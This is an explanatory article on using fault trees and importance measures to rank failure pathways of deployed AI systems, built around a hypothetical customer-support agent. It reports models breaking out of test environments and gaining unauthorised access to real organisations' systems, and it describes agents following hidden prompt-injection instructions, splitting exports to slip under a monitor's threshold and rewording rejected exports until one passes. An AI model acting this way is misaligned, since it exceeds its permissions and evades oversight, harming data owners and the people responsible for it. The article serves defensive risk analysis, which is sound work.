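# Ranking the failure pathways of deployed AI systems with fault trees and expert-estimated probabilities

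## Fault trees and the missing failure records of AI systems

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how an unwanted outcome could happen and how likely it is. An analyst starts from the outcome and reasons backwards through its causes until each is simple enough to assign a probability to. The tree shows which combinations of failures produce the outcome, and the probabilities let the analyst rank those failures by their share of the risk. Engineers developed the method for missiles and reactors, and they use the rankings to decide which repairs and protections to pay for.

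A company that deploys an AI system also has to choose between measures, such as adding a human reviewer or tightening the system's permissions, because it can rarely afford them all. It usually has no record of past failures to base the probabilities on, so experts have to estimate most of them.

### How a fault tree works

Consider a house with one battery-powered smoke alarm. The outcome to prevent is a fire that burns while the alarm stays silent. This is the top event, the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree. It needs two things at once: a fire has to start and the alarm has to fail. The alarm fails if its battery is dead or its sensor is faulty. Written out, the tree is:

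- A fire burns and no alarm sounds (top event, under an AND gate)
  - A fire starts (basic event)
  - The alarm stays silent (OR gate)
    - The battery is dead (basic event)
    - The sensor is faulty (basic event)

Basic events are the failures at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst assigns probabilities and does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide prepared for NASA, introduces the method with a tree that uses both gates, in which a system fails if part A fails and either part B or part C also fails.

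A cut set is any combination of basic events that brings about the top event. A minimal cut set is one that would no longer bring about the top event if any of its events were removed. In the house example, a fire, a dead battery and a faulty sensor together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the fire and the dead battery are enough. The two minimal cut sets are fire with dead battery and fire with faulty sensor, and each is a failure pathway. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a pathway, such as the alarm.

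Probabilities pass up the tree from the bottom. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the chance of a fire in a given year is 0.01, the chance that the battery is dead when the fire starts is 0.1, and the chance that the sensor is faulty is 0.02. The rules for combining them, which Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, sets out, are an addition for the OR gate and a multiplication for the AND gate:

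- Alarm silent: 0.1 + 0.02 − (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.118
- Fire and alarm silent: 0.01 × 0.118 = 0.00118

The first line subtracts the case in which battery and sensor have both failed, because the sum counts it twice. The result is about one unnoticed fire in 850 years.

For large trees, analysts usually use the rare-event approximation, which multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results. Here the battery pathway has a probability of 0.001 and the sensor pathway 0.0002, for a total of 0.0012. This is slightly too high because it double-counts the case where both pathways fail, but the error stays small as long as the probabilities are small.

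Even these few probabilities can guide spending. A battery that never died would lower the probability of the top event from 0.00118 to 0.0002, while a sensor that never failed would lower it only to 0.001. If the two repairs cost the same, the household should pay for the battery.

Both calculations assume that the basic events are independent, which means that a fire doesn't make a silent alarm more likely. But if the alarm ran on mains power, one wiring fault could start the fire and cut off the alarm. The calculation at the AND gate would then have to use the probability of a silent alarm given a fire. If that probability were 0.5, the top event would have a probability of 0.005, more than four times the earlier figure.

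### From missiles to reactors

Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, three trees gave a complete overview of that system, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. An early estimate of Apollo's chance of success was so low that NASA turned away from quantified risk assessment until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The first large-scale use was in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, credit that study with showing that analysts could split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine them into an estimate for the whole.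 The Commission issued a fault tree handbook in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### What a failure record supplies

For ordinary equipment, the probability of a basic event comes from records of failures and operating time. Jahanian gives the example of a safety valve that fails 1.5 times in a million hours and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The chance that it fails during the year is about 1.3 percent. A failure goes unnoticed until the next test, on average for half the year, so the chance that the valve is out of action at any given moment is about half that, or 0.66 percent. The calculation is simple because both the failures and the hours have been recorded, and because next year's valve will be much like this year's.

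AI deployments seldom meet these conditions, although people do record failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on volunteers and press reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records from 2022 to 2026 that involve AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as text. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A deployer could well want to know the probability of that event, but the catalogue cannot supply it, for several reasons.

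The first is uneven reporting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel of six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. The chances of passing each stage multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dramatic failure has an 80 percent chance of passing each stage and a quiet one 40 percent. About 26 percent of the dramatic failures would reach the database, against 0.4 percent of the quiet ones. If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain 64 times as many dramatic failures as quiet ones, and a ranking based on those counts would be badly wrong.

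The size of these losses is unknown, but their direction is fairly clear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Incidents also attract more reports when AI is in the news and fewer as its use becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an incident index for insurers, suggests that the second effect, growing under-reporting, is probably by far the larger.

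The share of records in the agent registry that involve harm depends heavily on who publishes them. Of the 487 records, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved actual harm. The other 202 are attacks in the wild or spontaneous failures, and 179 of them did. In the part of the registry that covers generative systems acting on their own, harm occurred in 24 percent of records, but the share rises to 40 percent when Kumar and colleagues leave out the ten most prolific sources. In the same part, harm occurred in 8 percent of records for simple assistants and 54 percent for fully autonomous systems. The mix of sources differs sharply between these two groups, and neither percentage is a chance of failure per use, so the gap does not measure how dangerous autonomy is.

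Estimating the probability of failure per use requires a count of uses. For self-driving cars, California's motor vehicle department records the miles driven. For deepfake software, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses a proxy based on how many users have starred the main code repositories. Kumar and colleagues have no count of deployed agents or agent runs, and they state that their registry cannot yield failure rates. A deployer can count its own runs, but one company will normally have seen few serious failures, and it cannot learn from other companies' failures while their records stay private.

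A fault tree also needs a probability for each basic event, not just the rate of the top event, and this requires knowing what failed before the top event occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed for this analysis. For example, a report of a deleted database does not show how often agents ignore an instruction, or how often their permissions are too broad when they do.

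Finally, the systems change, and Jackson and colleagues point out that improvements in the underlying models can suddenly shift the probabilities of the associated risks. Most of the records a deployer collected over two years would be for models it no longer used. This seems the hardest of the problems to fix, because better reporting would not help.

### The incidents of 2026

The gap in failure records has narrowed somewhat. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real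 organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misconfiguration.

This is a rare case in which both the number of failures and the total number of runs are known. About one run in 23,500 failed. However, four of the six failed runs hit the same organisation in the same exercise, and Anthropic treats them as one incident. Counted that way, the rate is about one incident in 47,000 runs.

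Neither figure would serve a deployer well. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany the released products, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A deployer's fault tree would need the rate at which the safeguards fail, and these runs contain no evidence on it. The three models also behaved differently. The oldest continued its attack after identifying the target as real, another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but the differences give little support for applying one model's failure rate to the next. The earliest incidents, from April, went undetected until Anthropic looked for them in July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

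More detail may follow from formal European investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open as early as December 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Rules that ask for risk modelling

Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for the kind of analysis that fault trees provide. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 3.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code agree to model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, starting from written scenarios of how the harm could occur. The measure doesn't specify a method, and according to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Under Measure 3.4, signatories also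 agree to estimate probability and severity, but they may use a verbal score such as "moderate" instead of a number.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It too lets developers choose the method. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those reports are exempt from the public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027. The threshold for reporting is also high, so a deleted company database would not normally count.

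Both sets of rules apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. Neither requires a firm that only deploys one to draw a fault tree. A firm that draws one anyway will do it for a practical reason, to spend its safeguards budget well.

There are reasons to doubt that the tree can help. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only the faults its analysts consider realistic, and an AI system in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody listed. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on, and there is little such data for AI.

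A ranking may need less than that, though. In the smoke alarm example, both pathways include the chance of a fire, so an expert who overstated it tenfold would overstate the top event tenfold but still rank the battery above the sensor. Only an error of more than a factor of five in the battery's probability relative to the sensor's would reverse the order. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in engineered systems a small share of the basic events usually dominates, often by orders of magnitude. With gaps that wide, a ranking could stay the same despite considerable misjudgement. But nobody can assume that AI deployments have such gaps, or that expert errors will leave the ranking unchanged, so it remains an open question whether a deployer can use expert estimates in a fault tree to decide which safeguard to fund.

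## Building a fault tree for a deployed AI agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer customer support requests. The agent reads incoming email and can export customer records, for example to send someone a copy of their own data. Every export must pass a monitor (a program that screens it for signs of misuse) and then a human reviewer. The company wants to know how its customers' data could reach the wrong people and which failures matter most. The company and all its numbers are made up for illustration.

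### Fixing the top event

"A data leak" would be too vague a top event because it would cover both a single misaddressed email and an employee who steals the whole database. PTC's *System Definition*, a manual page from a maker of fault tree software, warns that a vague top event can make a tree too large, complex and unfocused. Vagueness also makes the probabilities hard to estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) illustrates the method with a disinformation campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". Two experts could give very different probabilities for that event only because they disagree about what counts as destabilised.

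The company therefore chooses a serious unauthorised release of data within a year as the tree's top event. It defines "serious" as the records of at least 1,000 customers reaching someone who has no right to them. At the end of a year, the company should be able to tell whether this happened.

The analyst also has to set the system boundary. Here it includes the agent, its mailbox, the export tool, the monitor, the reviewer and the settings that connect them. It excludes a thief with direct access to the database and a break-in at the firm that supplies the model. Those dangers may be larger than any inside the boundary, but a ranking drawn from this tree leaves them out.

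Each fault tree examines only one top event, so if the company also worries that the agent might delete records, it needs a second tree. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide to the method for AI systems from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists this limit as a drawback. Because the effort adds up, a defence reliability manual from the UK's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) advises choosing top events and the level of detail carefully.

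### Working downward

The analyst next identifies what the top event requires. The agent has to attempt a release, and the checks have to fail to stop it. Both are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate.

An attempt can result from an attack or from the agent's own error. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker can hide an instruction in an email, for example as white text on a white background, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the company. The agent can also make an error such as attaching the full customer table when one customer asked for one record.

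The checks can fail in two ways as well. The monitor and the reviewer can both miss the attempt, or a configuration fault can let exports skip both of them. The complete tree is:

- A serious unauthorised release of data within a year (top event, under an AND gate)
  - The agent attempts a release (OR gate)
    - It follows a hidden instruction (I)
    - It makes an error of its own (E)
  - The checks fail (OR gate)
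    - Both checks miss the attempt (AND gate)
      - The monitor misses it (M)
      - The reviewer misses it (R)
    - A configuration fault lets exports skip both checks (C)

The five basic events have these invented probabilities:

| Basic event | Meaning of the probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Chance in a year that a hidden instruction leads to an attempt | 0.3 |
| E | Chance in a year that the agent's own error leads to an attempt | 0.2 |
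| M | Chance that the monitor misses an attempt | 0.1 |
| R | Chance that the reviewer misses an attempt | 0.2 |
| C | Chance that the configuration fault is present when an attempt occurs | 0.01 |

Only I and E depend on the length of the time window. The other three are chances of failure when an attempt occurs, so they would be the same for a month as for a year. The calculation also treats all five events as independent, although an email that fools the monitor may well fool the reviewer too.

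Another simplification is that the tree includes at most one attempt a year. If a hidden instruction and an error occur in the same year, they count as a single attempt with two causes, so the checks have only one chance to fail.

This assumption has a large effect on how the two failures compare. Given one attempt, the chance that both checks miss it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, twice the chance of the configuration fault. If the agent instead made ten attempts in a year, and the checks' misses were independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that at least one attempt got past both checks would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. A configuration fault that lasted all year would still have a probability of 0.01. The misses would then be about 18 times as likely as the fault, and repairing the configuration would look much less urgent. CSIRO also lists the method's poor ability to capture time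 as a drawback, and that limitation affects the ranking when an agent makes repeated attempts.

### From gates to pathways

To find the minimal cut sets, Jahanian uses a procedure called MOCUS, which starts at the top of the tree and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together on one line, while each input of an OR gate gets a line of its own. For the support agent, the steps are:

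1. The top event becomes one line: attempt, checks fail.
2. The attempt splits into two causes, which gives two lines: I, checks fail; and E, checks fail.
3. The failure of the checks splits in two on each line, which gives four: I, both miss; I, C; E, both miss; and E, C.
4. "Both miss" becomes M and R on the same line, which leaves I-M-R, I-C, E-M-R and E-C.

The last step is to delete any line that contains the whole of another. Here there is none, so all four are minimal cut sets. Multiplying the probabilities within each gives:

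| Pathway | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I-M-R: hidden instruction, missed by monitor and reviewer | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.006 |
| E-M-R: agent's own error, missed by monitor and reviewer | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.004 |
| I-C: hidden instruction, checks skipped | 0.3 × 0.01 | 0.003 |
| E-C: agent's own error, checks skipped | 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 0.015 |

The list of pathways is useful even without the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which routes to quantify and protect first, because these sets are the most direct ways for a system to fail. The two pathways through the configuration fault look worst by that standard, since each needs only two failures and the others need three. Ranking the pathways by probability reverses that order, because a configuration fault is rare and missed attempts are not.

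The total of 0.015 is the rare-event approximation. The exact probability takes only three lines, because the two halves of this tree have no events in common:

- Attempt: 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44
- Checks fail: 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298
- Both: 0.44 × 0.0298 = 0.0131

That is about one serious release in 76 years. The approximation is 14 percent too high, a larger error than in the smoke alarm example, because I and E are not rare and would both occur in 6 percent of years. Jahanian describes a tighter upper limit, which multiplies the chances that each pathway does not occur and subtracts the result from one. Here it gives 0.0149, which is hardly an improvement, because the formula treats the pathways as independent even though they share events. Still, a 14 percent error is small compared with the uncertainty in the five probabilities.

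### How the choice of events changes the ranking

Much of this result comes from the person who drew the tree, which is easy to forget. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that fault trees look objective, yet someone has to use "educated intuition" to decide how to structure the problem.

Some of these decisions do not affect the results. The University of Nottingham's *fault tree analysis presentation* shows two trees of different shapes that have the same minimal cut sets. The support agent's tree could likewise have started with an OR gate over four branches, one for each pathway, without changing any number in the table.

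The choice of basic events can change which pathway ranks first. Suppose the analyst splits the hidden instruction into three events, according to whether it arrives in the text of an email, in an attachment or on a linked web page. If each has a probability of 0.1 and no two occur in the same year, their combined probability is still 0.3. The pathway I-M-R, with its probability of 0.006, becomes three pathways of 0.002 each, so the agent's own error, at 0.004, now ranks first. The danger has not changed, but a manager who reads only the top line would now spend money on making the agent more accurate instead of on blocking hidden instructions.

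Merging events can also mislead. If the analyst replaced M and R with a single event, "the checks miss the attempt", the top event would have the same probability, but the company could no longer use the tree to choose between a better monitor and a better reviewer.

A sensible rule is to split events only as far as the available safeguards differ. If one filter would block hidden instructions from all three sources, they belong together in I. If the company can buy a scanner that covers only attachments, attachments need their own event. The spending decision should therefore determine the tree's level of detail, and a tree that an engineer drew for another purpose may have the wrong level.

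How the analyst divides the events can also influence experts' probability estimates. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* shows that people's estimates are biased towards equal probabilities for the listed events. The proposed explanation is that people start by giving each event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. If the list has two causes of an attempt, hidden instructions and the agent's own error, the starting point for error is 50 percent of attempts. Splitting hidden instructions into three kinds lowers that starting point to 25 percent.

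The effect has held up fairly well. Ding and Feldman repeated four earlier experiments on it in 2025 with 603 American participants, according to Peer Community In, a platform where researchers review each other's studies. They report support for the effect in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, but describe it as more dependent on context than they had expected.

### What happens to a missing branch

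An analyst can also leave out a cause. If nobody had thought of the configuration fault, the support agent's tree would contain only the pathways I-M-R and E-M-R, and the top event would have a probability of 0.44 × 0.02 = 0.0088 instead of 0.0131. The omission would distort the advice drawn from the tree more than the total. A perfect monitor would appear to remove all the risk, when a third of it would remain because exports that skip the checks never reach the monitor.

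Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people looking over a fault tree notice such a gap, in an experiment published in 1978 and reprinted in *Fault Trees* (2012). They showed college students a tree of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions that each left out three of the six main branches but kept the seventh. The instructions warned that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure belonged to each branch on their sheet.

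If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the averages, shown here as percentages, along with those of professional mechanics who later did the same task:

| Branch | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, pruned tree 1 (29) | Students, pruned tree 2 (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree 1 (16) |
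|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – | 41 | 48 |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 | 11 | – |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – | 10 | 23 |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 | 25 | – |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 | 3 | – |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 | 6 | 22 |
| Correct share for "all other", going by the full tree | – | 47 | 61 | – | 44 |

With the first pruned tree, the students should have raised "all other problems" from 8 to 47 percent, but they raised it only to 14. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could see. A second study found the same pattern, and people in it who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall. Omitting branches can therefore make the top event look less likely and the listed causes look more important.

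The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. On the same pruned tree, the students moved about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems", and the mechanics moved about two fifths. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the pruning, though they still did not adjust fully.

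The table also shows that pruning inflated the shares of the remaining branches but kept them in the same order as in the full tree, in all three groups. The students even kept the battery's share at about 1.4 times the fuel system's. But a ranking in the right order is still a poor guide to spending if it omits the most important cause, and the second pruned tree left out the battery, the largest cause in the full tree.

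*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees (1994)* tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes missing from a fault tree. They may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't show, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that the tree's creator included everything important. The first was a broad threat to such estimates, and the second made them worse. This suggests asking experts to list causes themselves before they see the tree. Adding a branch for "other causes" is also worthwhile, but experts will probably underestimate its probability.

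Causes that depend on how a system works as a whole are especially easy to miss. Slovic and colleagues list this among typical expert oversights and give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

### The objection from STPA

Some safety engineers think that fault trees encourage this kind of oversight. Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, including those in which no part has failed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They argue that traditional hazard analysis works best when failures come from broken components and the system behaves predictably and does not learn. AI systems often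 don't meet these conditions, and they can create risk "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended".

An STPA analyst starts by identifying the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst next maps who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives, then looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and the reasons they might occur.

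Applied to the support agent, this could turn up the following case. The monitor sends any export of more than 500 records to the reviewer and approves smaller ones automatically. The agent has learned that large exports take a long time, so it splits a request for 5,000 records into ten exports of 500. The monitor applies its rule correctly, the reviewer receives nothing to review, and the agent does its job efficiently. If the person who asked had no right to the records, a serious release has occurred even though no component failed.

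A fault tree would not necessarily have missed this, because a basic event doesn't have to be a breakdown. Event M occurs when the monitor misses the attempt, whether because its software has crashed or because its rule has a gap. Touzet and colleagues give an example of STPA that could also fit into a fault tree. An automated policy check approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, the human override comes too late, and a malicious user obtains instructions for making a pathogen. Written as a cut set, this would look much like I-M-R, with a disguised request, a check that misses it and a person who doesn't stop it in time.

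The stronger part of the objection is that an analyst who thinks in terms of failures is unlikely to think of the split export. Someone who estimates M by asking how often the monitor's software goes wrong would leave it out. STPA prompts the analyst to ask what each controller can and cannot detect, and this monitor cannot detect that ten exports belong together.

The company could therefore combine the two methods, using STPA to search for unsafe interactions and then adding them to the fault tree as basic events. Suppose 2 percent of attempts would get through as split exports, independently of the other failures. Adding this as a third input under "the checks fail" would raise the probability of the top event from 0.0131 to 0.0216. Each new pathway would need only two events, the attempt and the gap in the rule, and together the new pathways would be as likely as I-M-R and E-M-R combined.

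Touzet and colleagues write that analysts of complex systems often combine techniques, but the pairing they describe is fault trees with event trees, not with STPA. An event tree follows the possible outcomes of an initial event step by step, and fault trees supply the probability that each safety system fails along the way. The case for combining STPA with fault trees therefore rests more on the logic of the two methods than on results from past use.

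Some of what STPA can describe will not fit into a fault tree. For example, if the agent reworded each rejected export until one passed, every rejection would change the next attempt. A fault tree cannot represent this loop because its causes lead only upwards. The analyst could treat the whole exchange as one basic event, but would lose the detail of how it works.

STPA is not complete either. Barrett and colleagues' framework covers one simple type of control system and leaves systems with several AI agents to later work. It also produces scenarios without probabilities, so the company would still have to get the 2 percent estimate for split exports from another source. Testers could send the monitor a batch of split exports and count how many it approves, but it is harder to test how often the agent would split an export in normal use.

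## Fussell-Vesely and the other importance measures

The four pathways show how the support agent could release customer data, but the company has to spend its money on addressing the basic events within them. A better monitor, for example, would affect two pathways. An importance measure scores each basic event so that the company can compare the monitor with the reviewer, the configuration and the two causes of an attempt.

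Engineers use several such measures because a failure can be important in different ways. It may account for much of the risk today, or it may be rare now but have disastrous effects if it became common. Rausand warns in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability, that the literature does not always define the measures consistently.

### The measures and their values

The measures use the top event's probability, Q, and two hypothetical values of it. Q₀ is the probability if the basic event could never occur, and Q₁ is the probability if the basic event were certain to occur.

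If the monitor never missed an attempt, only the configuration fault could defeat the checks, so Q₀ is 0.44 × 0.01 = 0.0044. If the monitor missed every attempt, the checks would fail whenever the reviewer also missed the attempt or the configuration fault was present. That has probability 0.2 + 0.01 − (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.208, so Q₁ is 0.44 × 0.208 = 0.0915. Q is 0.0131.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
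|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) | (Q − Q₀) / Q | Share of the top event's probability that would vanish if the basic event could not occur |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | Q / Q₀ | How many times less likely the top event would become in that case |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | Q₁ / Q | How many times likelier the top event would become if the basic event were certain |
| Birnbaum importance (B) | Q₁ − Q₀ | How fast Q changes as the basic event's probability changes |
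| Differential importance measure (DIM) | B × Δp, divided by the sum of B × Δp over all basic events | Share of the total change in Q that comes from this basic event when every probability p changes by a small amount Δp |

For the support agent, with its invented probabilities, the first four measures have these values:

| Basic event | p | Q₀ | Q₁ | FV | RRW | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
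| M: monitor misses the attempt | 0.1 | 0.0044 | 0.0915 | 0.66 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.087 |
| R: reviewer misses the attempt | 0.2 | 0.0044 | 0.0480 | 0.66 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.044 |
| I: hidden instruction | 0.3 | 0.0060 | 0.0298 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.024 |
| C: configuration fault | 0.01 | 0.0088 | 0.4400 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 33.6 | 0.43 |
| E: agent's own error | 0.2 | 0.0089 | 0.0298 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.021 |

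The configuration fault ranks second from last by FV but first by both RAW and Birnbaum importance. A manager who saw only the FV column could reach the opposite conclusion from one who saw only the RAW or Birnbaum column.

### Removing a failure

FV is named after Fussell and Vesely, whom *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization* (2008) lists among the first writers on the importance of events in technological systems. Vesely later defined RRW and RAW with colleagues at the Battelle laboratories, in a study of reactor safety functions for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983), Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommend RRW for choosing the improvements that would reduce risk most.

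FV and RRW always give the same ranking, because RRW equals 1 / (1 − FV). FV is easier to read as a limit on how much of the risk an improvement can remove. In this tree, no improvement to the monitor can remove more than 66 percent of the risk.

FV also covers partial improvements, because Q is linear in the probability of each basic event when the other probabilities stay the same. Halving the monitor's miss rate would therefore remove 33 percent of the risk, half of the 66 percent, and doubling it would add 66 percent. This makes FV useful for spending decisions, since safeguards rarely eliminate a failure completely.

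The monitor and the reviewer have the same FV, even though the reviewer misses twice as many attempts, because perfecting either one would close the same two pathways. The company therefore can't use FV to choose which one to improve, and the choice depends on what each improvement costs.

The five FVs add up to 2.5, although each is a share of the same total, because every release involves at least two failures and preventing any one of them would have stopped it. There is therefore no particular reason to split a budget in proportion to FV.

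### Letting a failure happen

RAW measures how much the risk would rise if a fault were always present. Vesely and colleagues recommend it for deciding which features matter most in maintenance and reliability assurance, where the aim is to stop something good from getting worse. If the configuration fault became permanent, every attempt would succeed, and serious releases would go from one every 76 years to almost one every two years.

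The measure Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969 is the derivative of the top event's probability with respect to a basic event's probability. Rausand shows that it is also the probability that the basic event is critical, meaning that the other basic events are in a state where this one decides whether the top event occurs. The configuration fault is critical if there is an attempt and the monitor and reviewer would not both have missed it, which has a probability of 0.44 × 0.98 = 0.43.

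The three measures treat the event's own probability differently. Birnbaum importance does not depend on it. FV is Birnbaum importance times that probability, divided by Q. The configuration fault has about five times the Birnbaum importance of the monitor's misses but is a tenth as likely, so its FV is about half as large.

RAW favours rare events even more directly. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that an event's RAW can never exceed 1/p, where p is the event's probability. The limit is 100 for the configuration fault, 10 for the monitor's misses and 3.3 for hidden instructions. A hidden instruction therefore could not reach the configuration fault's RAW of 33.6, however the analyst drew the tree. A frequent failure has a low RAW because the present risk already includes most of the damage it can do.

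So preventing the configuration from deteriorating matters more than improving it. Making it perfect would remove a third of the risk, while letting it deteriorate could multiply the risk by up to 34. A routine check that the settings still send every export through the monitor would address the danger of deterioration.

Vrbanić and colleagues also distinguish two ways of reducing such a risk. The company could halve the chance of the configuration fault, from 0.01 to 0.005, or leave it unchanged and add an independent alarm that stops half of the exports that skip the checks. Either would lower the probability of a release by 16 percent, to 0.0110. But halving the chance of the fault would raise its RAW from 33.6 to about 40, while adding the alarm would lower it to about 20. The alarm leaves the company less dependent on one setting staying correct, an advantage that FV alone would not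 show.

### How the time window affects the scores

These comparisons are safest among the monitor, the reviewer and the configuration, because their probabilities, unlike those of the two causes of an attempt, do not depend on the time window. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, warns against comparing the Birnbaum importance of an initiating event's frequency with that of an ordinary probability, because their units differ. Vrbanić and colleagues add that RAW is in principle undefined for frequencies.

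Redrawing the tree for a week shows why this matters. If the causes of attempts are spread evenly over the year, the chance of a hidden instruction leading to an attempt in a given week is about 0.0068, and the chance for the agent's own error is about 0.0043. The effect on the scores is large:

| Basic event | FV, year | FV, week | RAW, year | RAW, week | Birnbaum, year | Birnbaum, week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
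| M | 0.66 | 0.66 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| R | 0.66 | 0.66 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| I | 0.55 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 90 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0.43 | 0.011 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 90 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

The configuration fault ranks first by RAW and Birnbaum importance in the yearly tree, but falls below the two causes of an attempt in the weekly tree, although nothing about the agent has changed. An attempt has close to an even chance of happening in a year but is unlikely in a week, so making it certain is a much bigger change in the weekly tree. The FV ranking changes less, but the agent's own error still moves ahead of the configuration fault. Their yearly FV scores, 0.32 and 0.33, were already too close to support a decision.

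### The case for Birnbaum importance

Specialists disagree about whether a measure should ignore the event's own probability. Haugen and Rausand note in *Importance of Basic Events* that Birnbaum importance does so, and that this may be a weakness. Laitonen and Niemelä, of Finland's nuclear safety regulator, consider it a strength. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, they argue for pairing Birnbaum importance with the failure probability instead of pairing FV with RAW.

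Their example is a water line with one pump and one valve, in which any failure stops the flow. The pipe fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel lowers the system's failure probability from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 47,000. The pipe's FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to 47,400, although the pipe is as reliable as before. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1, because a pipe failure stops the flow in either system.

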